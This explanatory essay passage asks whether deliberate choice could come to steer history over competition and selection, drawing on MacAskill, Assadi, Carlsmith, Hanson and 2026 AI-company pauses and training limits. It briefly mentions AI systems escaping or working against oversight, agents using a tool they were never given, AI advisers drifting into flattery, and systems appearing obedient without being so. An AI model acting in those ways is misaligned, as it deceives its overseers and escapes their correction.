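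### Whether AI is more like a market or a participant in one

In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. They argue that people should not think of these models mainly as intelligent agents. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know, a government form sorts people's lives into a few categories, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing, though each leaves out a great deal. On this view, the urgent questions are the ones societies have faced with earlier technologies of this kind, such as who gains power and whose knowledge gets lost.

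Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar comparison in a 2022 paper, "Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences". *The Third Artificial Intelligence* describes him as arguing that all three handle more information than any person could by reducing the world to bits, form entries or prices, and that they find patterns without understanding causes. People first defended each as neutral, then discovered the values built into it and began to regulate it.

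The comparison works well for a model that answers questions, but less well for agents that can plan. Unlike a price, an agent can look for ways to reach a goal. The agents on the wiki had a goal, and they found and used a tool that nobody had offered them. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that such an agent is still a summary of human writing with some tools attached, so even its plans come from other people. But human planners also learn most of what they know from their culture, and they are still agents.

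Danzig seems to recognize the difference, since he recommends supervising intelligent machines as an employer supervises staff, with probation, audits, promotion and removal, rather than certifying them once like factory equipment. Nobody has estimated how much the probation would cost.

Both descriptions can be true at different levels. Each wiki agent pursued a goal, but the names and phrases they shared spread without anyone planning it, much as prices emerge from the plans of buyers and sellers. If AI were only a cultural technology, only people could do the steering. Agents that plan over years could do some of it themselves, but they would have to contend with the culture that forms without direction among their own copies.

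## What it would take for deliberate choice to control these forces

Steering history would require some control over markets, competition, discovery, institutions and culture at the same time. According to *The Choice Transition*, a powerful agent or coalition could overcome the three barriers to steering if it had enough foresight to shape new forces as they appear, cared a good deal about long-term consequences, and could coordinate to do what it thought would be good. The world as a whole currently falls far short on all three.

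### How AI could help or prevent steering

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe six ways AI could matter. It could improve foresight by showing people how their actions affect the future and finding plans that serve long-term goals. It could also improve coordination. For example, two companies could each brief an AI negotiator on their secrets and delete it after the negotiators reached a deal, so the secrets would never leak. An AI inspector could search a rival's site and report only whether the rival was keeping its promises.

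AI systems could also control these forces themselves, alone or within a company or government that combined machine planning with human judgement. Automation could concentrate power, which would make coordination simpler because fewer people would have to agree. A ruler with reliable AI could manage a large territory in detail without deputies who might disobey. Voters might willingly give leaders more power if AI made it easier to find out what voters wanted and to hold leaders to it.

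The fifth effect works against steering. A company today can pay its staff more than it has to, or turn down a profitable but harmful contract, and still survive, partly because its rivals can't expand quickly and partly because their owners and employees have consciences. A rival run by AI might have neither limit. If such companies became common, anyone who put resources into broader values might soon lose influence to those who cared only about efficiency and growth.

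Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would permanently prevent a choice transition. They expect the competing systems to work for people or groups who could eventually agree to stop. But that might not happen if too many of the systems escaped oversight or began to work against it.

Finally, automated research could make all of this happen very quickly. One group might gain control of the future while everyone else is still trying to understand the latest inventions.

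None of these effects would directly make anyone care more about the distant future. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's essay that this could change if new medicine lets rulers live indefinitely, because even a selfish ruler would then have a reason to plan centuries ahead.

### Assadi's three ways to stop competition

According to Assadi, a world government or strong coordination among many independent powers could keep competition from deciding the future. He thinks a strong advantage for defenders could do the same without coordination.

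A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that hardly anyone wants to spread. It might form voluntarily, as national elites adopt similar rules and hand powers to international bodies. A new ideology could also create one. Someone in the year 600 might have asked whether the Persian or the Byzantine Empire would control the Middle East and North Africa, and would not have considered Islam, which did not yet exist.

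The other route is conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and Assadi imagines that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to, say, 95 per cent. That would be a much bigger leap than Britain's. Britain's economy became about 17 times as large relative to the rest of the world's, and the same multiplication would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75. Other countries might still avoid conquest if they had nuclear weapons.

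A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to remain habitable.

#### Agreement without a government

People sometimes solve such problems without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved one along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched for cheats and enforced the rules themselves.

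States find this harder, even when a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70. They may still fight if they disagree about the odds, and this disagreement can be hard to settle because a country often can't prove its strength without giving away military secrets. The weaker country may also fear that its rival will use the new territory to demand the rest.

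Technology might reduce both problems. Cryptographic methods could let a country prove one fact about its forces without revealing anything else. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it. But each side would have to trust the machines. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

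#### Strong defences and the division of space

A group with a strong enough defence can keep its way of life without other groups' agreement. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept theirs for thousands of years after farming spread across the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

MacAskill thinks space settlement could give defenders a permanent advantage over attackers. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them. But if, at technological maturity, holding a star system still takes far fewer resources than seizing one, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would then leave nearly everything with the groups that were strongest at the start, while an auction would leave it with the richest.

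This division could come soon after powerful AI. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

Safe borders would protect people from conquest, but would not give anyone control over what happened within those borders. Values could still drift within each star system, and ideas could still travel between systems by radio. The borders would also become safe only after the race to claim the stars. If that race rewarded agents that pursued only growth, defence dominance would protect their gains just as it protected everyone else's.

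### The chance that all three fail

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He leaves the numbers to the reader. Suppose someone puts the chances of failure at 60, 60 and 50 per cent. The bound is then

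0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

or 18 per cent. To get it down to 1 per cent with three equal chances, each would have to be the cube root of 0.01, or about 21.5 per cent. So a person who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future needs to be nearly 79 per cent confident in each solution, even after assuming that the previous ones have failed. That is a lot of confidence, because the failures are probably linked. Countries that trust one another too little to form a world government will probably also struggle to make lasting treaties.

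The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first. If that chance is 20 per cent, the bound falls from 18 to 14.4 per cent.

The bound depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three solutions fail. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else anyone could prevent one, but this doesn't prove that there is no other way. Competition might favour a direction that most people like, as Millidge hopes. If, after all three failures, people still had a 30 per cent chance of getting a future they would have chosen, the bound in the original example would be 0.18 × 0.7, or 12.6 per cent.

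The true probability could also be much higher than the bound, because each solution only makes choice possible. Assadi says that people would need to know far more about the long-run effects of their actions, and he leaves open whether they ever will. In the example, at least one solution succeeds with a probability of 82 per cent. Suppose the people who benefit from it have only an even chance of understanding the future well enough to choose it. The probability of a future that nobody chose is then

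0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59

Better treaties alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

### How temporary power could become permanent

A group could end up ruling permanently even if it lacks the means to do so when it first takes power. MacAskill calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. Their rule could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology to make it permanent.

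Whether this works depends on how fast the danger falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and so on. The chance that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the leaders' chance of losing power stays at 10 per cent per period, they have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, and are certain to lose power eventually. The same is true if the chance falls too slowly. Suppose it is 10 per cent in the first period, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three, and so on. These chances add up without limit, so the leaders still eventually lose power. To have any chance of keeping power indefinitely, they need the danger to fall faster than this.

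MacAskill expects powerful people to try to entrench their values, because they have so often tried before. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. This is better evidence that rulers want to entrench their values than that they can. Mary's religious settlement lasted five years because she died without a child, but AI and medicine might remove death as an obstacle.

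#### Extending a pause a month at a time

The same process could also give people time to think. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a scenario in which the country that leads in AI pauses its most advanced development for a month. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and later a few more. MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is much easier to achieve than one lasting decades, and leaders would decide on each extension with better information and AI advice. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society on track for a nearly ideal outcome.

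Jacob Watts, a commenter, points out that rulers who want power will still want it after ten years and will have more means to keep it, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about pausing. Another commenter, OscarD, worries that opponents of a long pause will resist a short one if its supporters admit that it might get longer.

### Whether control could last

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replies that not ageing is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, and their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age biologically either, but it becomes harder to maintain as people keep modifying it. The plan for AI-enforced institutions relies on stored copies and regular checks as well as long life, so these examples don't refute it, but they do show that keeping values stable would depend mostly on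 the checks.

Hanson also expects any civilization from Earth to meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so the question is whether deliberate control could last until then, not forever. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth disappeared. Carlsmith doubts this, because the simplest explanation for the absence of visible aliens is that life is extremely rare. A billion years is more than three thousand times as long as our species has existed, so even if Hanson is right, a group that stayed in control for that long would have made most of the choices that matter to anyone on Earth.

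Aliens are a bigger problem for how the group steers. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization that had suppressed competition at home for a billion years would lose to aliens who had spent that time maximizing their power, or get caught in wasteful arms races with them.

#### Limits on prediction

MacAskill expects AI to forecast much further ahead, which would save rulers from losing power through simple mistakes. But people, unlike the weather, respond to the forecaster. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI booking services that learn to reserve restaurant tables they may not need. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. On a busy evening, hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty, although every system is doing its job well.

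One argument is that the more a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change that behaviour. In the extreme case, an AI trained only on the past could predict everything except how the world would respond to its use.

This doesn't make prediction hopeless. Suppose 100 people would visit a park if they heard no forecast, and every two visitors in the forecast persuade one person to stay at home. A naive forecast of 100 brings only 50 people. But a forecaster who takes this effect into account can solve

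f = 100 − f/2

and correctly predict about 67. The problem is much harder when many forecasters are adapting to one another, since there may be several stable outcomes and small details can decide between them. A group that wanted reliable forecasts would therefore have a reason to reduce the number of independent rivals, which is a dangerous incentive.

#### Whether intelligence ever escapes selection

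In *Intelligence or Evolution?*, the AI researcher Ramana Kumar asks more generally whether the best explanation of how the future turns out will be that someone wanted it that way or that selective forces favoured it. Kumar is highly uncertain. People regularly get what they plan for, and smarter agents should do so more often. But evolution and competition explain much of the past, and the world still looks more like a marketplace than a single decision-maker.

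In the discussion below the essay, Kumar asks whether any intelligence will ever make selection permanently irrelevant. One commenter answers that an AI system could do so by preventing every copying error, using perhaps 0.001 per cent of its resources. Another replies that error correction keeps the copies identical but doesn't stop a system's goals from changing as its reasoning improves.

Schmied suggests in his comment on *The Choice Transition* that selection may be part of learning itself. To get better at anything, a civilization has to try things and keep what works, and each such search can select something that is merely good at getting chosen.

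People can use selection without losing control to it. An engineer who tests a hundred wings and keeps the best one is using selection for a chosen purpose. The danger is that the test may select for something other than that purpose. If leaders keep the AI advisers whose advice they like and replace the rest, they will gradually surround themselves with flatterers, even if every adviser started out honest and was copied correctly. A steering group would have to watch for this in all its decisions, for as long as it wanted to keep learning.

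### Whether anyone should control competition

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone could stop harmful competition. Doing so would take great foresight and control, including control over conflicts within the group in charge. The group would have to keep its values from drifting without preventing growth and discovery. People also tend to start valuing money or power for its own sake, and those who do may gain an advantage. Carlsmith isn't sure that even a technologically mature civilization could shape the world however it wanted, though many writers assume it could.

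Even if control is possible, it may do more harm than good. Carlsmith mentions the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that suppresses every group that might outcompete it does something similar. People who favour central control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they might get tyranny, incompetence or an end to discovery instead.

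We can illustrate the choice with invented values. Suppose a future of open competition is worth 20, wise control is worth 100, and tyranny is worth −50. If p is the chance that an attempt at control turns out wisely and it otherwise ends in tyranny, the attempt is worth making when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 20

This requires p to be above about 47 per cent. If failure meant only stagnation worth 0, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. People who agree about the dangers of competition can therefore disagree about whether to control it, because they differ on how badly they expect governments to fail.

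Hanson is among those who expect bad failures. MacAskill wants to limit competition between values so that people have time to debate them, perhaps with international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to do this could make its own values permanent, and that values would probably converge faster under such an authority than under open competition.

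Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves agents that pursue only growth. A ban on creating such agents would require much less power than managing every kind of rivalry, and it would leave most people free to compete as they do now. Someone would still have to inspect what others were building.

#### C. S. Lewis on the last free generation

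Successful deliberate control could be a problem too. In the passage from *The Abolition of Man* that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote, C. S. Lewis says each generation has power over the next because it shapes the world they inherit, but also rebels against its parents and so limits their power. He warns that if one generation gained complete control over its descendants, this balance would end and everyone born later would be "the patients of that power".

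According to MacAskill, if designers can choose the preferences of new minds, a dictator won't need secret police, because the population will sincerely support the regime. A democracy could do similar damage by designing citizens to share the moral opinions of its time. Scientists sometimes say that their field advances as older scientists die and newcomers replace them, and moral progress may also depend on newcomers who don't already agree with their elders.

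Lewis added that the rulers might not really be in charge. Once they had abandoned every inherited standard of right and wrong, they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and those come from heredity, digestion and chance. Complete human control over nature would then put nature back in control. His argument goes too far if rulers can keep some of their inherited values and reflect on them, but it is a good reason not to assume that a deliberate decision is free of undirected forces.

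### What AI companies did in 2026

The leading AI companies are a small test of the three criteria. Many of their leaders say they care about the long run, and they know more than most people about what is coming, but the companies are racing each other.

AI companies do sometimes hold back models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

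Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company wanted stronger safeguards first and was not responding to a safety incident. It was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related problems, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. This is close to MacAskill's idea of a short pause that can be extended, although smaller research projects continued.

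Competition has also led companies to loosen their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

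These cases are consistent because both companies could accept a delay of weeks or months when they chose its length themselves, but neither wanted to make an open-ended promise that its rivals hadn't made. The delays also concerned only each company's own next model, a much smaller decision than which forces will shape the next century.

People who agree on the danger can still disagree about how to respond, even within a company. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

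#### Using competition to improve safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to use competition to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Like Hayek's chemist growing a crystal, he is trying to create conditions in which many separate decisions produce the result he wants.

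The method works best for a company that is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up everyone else, a tension Amodei acknowledges. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards both better safety and superintelligence. He doesn't think the safety practices at the top are good enough to make that a good trade.

#### A common limit on training

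OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct kind of coordination in November. As Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains, developers would promise not to pass a certain level of capability until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. They would measure capability partly by log-perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text of N tokens it is

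−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI published its models' scores on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 when models began regularly solving long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Pachocki admits that the figures help competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

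The scores also show how limited the companies' foresight is. Pachocki extends the curve and expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent. But he also writes, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −120 for both. A model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 1.0, while one that divides it into 160 scores 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

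Cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model could score terribly on ordinary text and so stay within a perplexity limit. They think a limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

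Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and considers this kind of score an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The score measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when developers teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

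Two competitors have now shared data that companies normally keep secret. This reduces the problem of hidden information that Assadi describes, but they have not yet solved the problem of commitment.

#### Promises that outsiders can check

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its six-week delay to pretraining, because outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the actual one. The post accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic also disclosed one to investors and could face legal trouble if that statement were false. The disclosure warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

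Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would slow companies more when AI is advancing faster. If it takes 180 days to develop a new model, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about 40 per cent longer. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long. Slowing down matters most when development is that fast, but companies would also gain the most then by breaking the rule.

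In September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, and that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

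Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators with access similar to employees', as well as limits on speed. Such a law could stop American companies from undercutting one another, much as a rule about filters could save the fish farmers in Alexander's lake, but it could not bind China. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He proposes that the United States seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

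## What undirected forces could still do once deliberate choice dominates

A group that could keep new forces from growing might still choose to let some grow. According to *The Choice Transition*, new forces could appear after the transition, as long as the people or AI systems in control understood and accepted them before they had much influence.

The essay's example comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people. Suppose those in control reflect long and seriously on what they ought to want. Someone finds a clever rebuttal to a well-known problem called the repugnant conclusion, which leads to a new theory of population ethics that the group adopts and acts on. Any later explanation of why the world contained the people it did would have to include the rebuttal.

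### How one argument could decide how many people live

The repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit stated in 1984, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, we can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and colleagues, 2021, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*).

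This follows from the simple view that a future is better if it contains more total well-being. Ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have 1 trillion units between them. Two trillion people with one unit each have 2 trillion, so on this view their world is better.

Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by counting an extra life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a threshold c. The value of n people with well-being w each is then

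n × (w − c)

If c is 2, the ten billion people are worth 980 billion and the two trillion are worth −2 trillion, so the theory ranks the smaller population far higher. But this theory also has an unwelcome result. It ranks adding one person with a miserable life of −50 units above adding 100 people whose lives are just worth living, at one unit each, because the first changes the total by −52 and the second by −100.

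Today, arguments about c mostly affect what philosophers write. But for a group deciding how to settle a galaxy, raising c from 0 to 2 could mean trillions fewer people, each much better off.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe such a theory as a force built "on top of" deliberate steering, in the way that life and culture rest on physics. The group would still be steering, but a good explanation of events would have to include what happened during its reflection. They suggest that arguments could keep producing new forces after the transition, when the group already has its other rivals under control. They don't claim that this is a new kind of force, since they note in a footnote that arguments may already explain part of what happens in the world.

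### Arguments in the abolition of slavery

*Argument and Change in World Politics* (Crawford 2002) studies how ethical arguments helped to end slavery, forced labour and colonial rule. Crawford says that even governments that use force argue about why they should, and that they also have to persuade, because forcing others to comply becomes very expensive over long periods. Many scholars of international relations think instead that power settles such matters and that what people say makes little difference.

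On her account, a practical argument has a goal, a belief about what would achieve it, and a conclusion about what to do. Opponents can attack any of these, or say that the proposed action isn't feasible. British defenders of the slave trade, for example, said that the country needed a strong navy and that slave ships trained sailors for it. Abolitionists attacked the goal by denying that any national advantage could justify the trade. They also attacked the belief, using crew records collected by Thomas Clarkson that showed the trade killed sailors at a terrible rate. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

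In a later chapter of *Argument and Change in World Politics*, Crawford accepts that economics and the balance of power offer powerful rival explanations. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that they were still growing and profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade. The government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, which is hard to explain if abolition was just a way to save money. But a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had shown that keeping slavery could be costly too. The arguments against slavery probably mattered a good deal, but they were not the only cause of abolition.

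Arguments might need less help to influence events once deliberate choice dominates. A group that had suppressed most military and economic rivalry would have removed many of the other causes that shape what happens.

### Persuasion without better arguments

People also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an argument. Zuber and 28 coauthors agree, for different reasons, that an acceptable theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but wouldn't mind if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

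One of the 29, the economist Dean Spears, announced the paper in a forum post, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), and readers disagreed about whether philosophers should publish such statements. One objected to a hint of social pressure, since the paper offered little new argument but a long list of distinguished names. Another suggested that an academic might sign to appear beside famous colleagues, and that a junior researcher might drop a promising idea after reading in the statement that the topic gets too much attention. Defenders replied that a field, like a person, has to reason about how it spends its time, and that repeating good arguments is useful if people have ignored them. Spears pointed out that joint statements are common in other fields and that this one takes a substantive position.

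The critics didn't accuse anyone of signing for the prestige, and the paper may well be right about population ethics. But the processes that worried them could operate in any group that deliberates. Members of a steering group might defer to whoever is most admired, or settle on a theory because they heard it first. The result would then depend on something none of them had chosen as a reason.

### Voting and reflection as approved routes

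Some people might want the future to depend on deliberation they can't predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI systems would stop coups and correct accidental drift, but carry out the result of a vote. This would suit founders who are very uncertain about what they want, because they could guarantee later generations good conditions for thinking and leave the conclusions open.

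Some constitutions already work partly like this. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers of the German parliament can amend most of the country's Basic Law, but not its commitments to human dignity and democracy.

Such limits matter because a vote can abolish voting, and afterwards no vote can bring it back. Suppose each generation has a 1 per cent chance of abolishing it. The chance that voting survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it survives 500 is under 1 per cent. More generally, Finnveden and his colleagues point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. Founders who want to keep a question open therefore have to make the procedure for answering it permanent, perhaps using the same methods a dictator would use to make one answer permanent.

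The founders would also have to decide who can vote. Suppose a million people live under such an institution, and 10,000 of them are uploads who double their number every month. After seven months there are 1.28 million uploads, who can outvote the other 990,000 residents. The constitution has not changed, but elections now favor whoever copies fastest. Requiring each voter to prove that they are a unique person would prevent fake voters, but it would not help here if every copy is a person. The founders would therefore need a rule about copying as well.

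### Competition as a tool

A steering group might also use competition deliberately. For Assadi, the important distinction is between competition that somebody set up for a purpose and competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions with no coherent purpose. Two companies may compete equally hard for customers in either case, but only in the first can someone say what the competition is for and change it when it stops working.

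*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such a market can be created intentionally or arise spontaneously, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes. No single company or country controls how permeable it is, so changing course would require coordination.

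How easily shocks can pass between a market of AI agents and the rest of the economy matters because agents trade too fast for people to intervene. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, and many researchers blame the interaction of automated trading programs. A separate currency for AI agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could keep a crash among agents from spreading. Some connection would have to remain, because a market that never affected the outside world would be useless.

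Tomašev and colleagues also propose an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Everyone's agent gets the same amount of currency and bids for shared resources such as computing power and data. The outcome is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Suppose each person starts with 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 70 for an hour on a fast computer, and Ben's pays 40 for a set of medical records. The outcome is fair if Ana prefers the hour and 30 credits to the records and 60 credits, and Ben prefers the reverse.

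Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good. Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, who could spend the gains on even better agents. The researchers warn that this could entrench privilege and even produce a new class structure. A market designed for equality could therefore create inequality over time unless someone keeps correcting it.

### An example in which prices decide who votes

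A hypothetical coalition of 100 members has completed a choice transition. Each member has one vote, and changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The coalition owns a data centre that supplies 10,000 units of computing power a month, and it sets up a market to share them out. Every member gets 100 credits a month. If they all spend their credits, a unit costs one credit.

The coalition also wants its members to vote carefully, so it requires each of them to have an AI system review the month's proposals before voting. The review takes 10 units, which at first is a tenth of a member's allowance.

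Forty of the members run companies that could do valuable work with more computing power, so the coalition lets members buy extra credits with ordinary money. The companies' bids push the price up by 5 per cent a month. After 48 months it is

1.05⁴⁸ ≈ 10.4

credits per unit. A review now costs 104 credits, more than the whole monthly allowance, and the 60 members without companies can no longer afford to vote. Changing the constitution used to take 67 votes if everyone took part. It now takes 27.

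No one broke a rule or planned to take away anyone's vote, and each decision had a sensible reason. For four years, members could have closed the exchange for outside money whenever they had the votes. After that, the market itself determines who can vote on it, and it has become an undirected force again because most of the people it harms have lost the means to change it.

The simplest fix is to reserve 1,000 units a month for reviews and forbid members to sell them. Tomašev and colleagues mention the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that some goods should be exchangeable only within their own sphere, so that money can buy a holiday but not a vote. The coalition would give up a tenth of the computing power it could otherwise sell. Even then, the companies could use what they buy to write more proposals and more persuasive arguments for them. To keep the market under control,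 the coalition would have to check regularly for such indirect influence while the 60 members could still vote.

In nineteenth-century Prussia, cities sorted voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class elected a third of the council. In Essen, the Krupp steel business grew so large that in several elections its owner was the only voter in the top class and chose a third of the councillors alone. Lawmakers had wanted rich men to have more influence, but economic growth gave one man that much without any further decision by lawmakers.

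### Learning as a way for selection to return

Members of the coalition could at least see the price rising. If learning involves selection, as Schmied suspects, unwanted traits could also spread inside a group's own thinking, where they would be harder to notice.

In his comment on *The Choice Transition*, Schmied mentions the "lottery ticket hypothesis" from machine learning as possible support. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a large neural network often contains a much smaller one that can learn the same task about as well on its own, if it starts from the same random numbers. One interpretation is that large networks learn well partly because they contain many random candidates, a few of which happen to suit the task. This is weak evidence about learning in general. Training also calculates which way to adjust each number instead of trying changes at random, and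 a student can learn a theorem by following its proof. But researchers usually have to try several ideas before they find a proof, so a group trying to discover anything difficult would probably need some selection.

In *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied connects his wider argument about competition to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people select strongly for it. The same problem could arise in the search for a moral theory. Suppose a steering group considers 100 theories and adopts the one its judges find most convincing, meaning the one with the most points for merit and appealing style combined. If the two scores are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the winner will have on average about 1.8 points for merit and 1.8 for style.

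The group has learned something, since the winner is much better than a typical theory. But it has selected just as strongly for pleasing the judges. If better judging halves the spread of the style scores, the winner will have about 2.2 points for merit and 0.6 for style, which is a large improvement but still leaves some unwanted selection. After many rounds, the theories might also have little room left to become truer but plenty to become more appealing.

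People may be able to keep this kind of selection under control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that natural selection works as well in software as in living things. *The Selfish Machine* points out that people can choose to copy only obedient systems, though it agrees that superintelligent AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they ended up "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision. The point about copying is a good reply to the claim that all selection produces selfishness. It is less reassuring if a system can appear obedient without being so, because people would then be selecting partly for the appearance.

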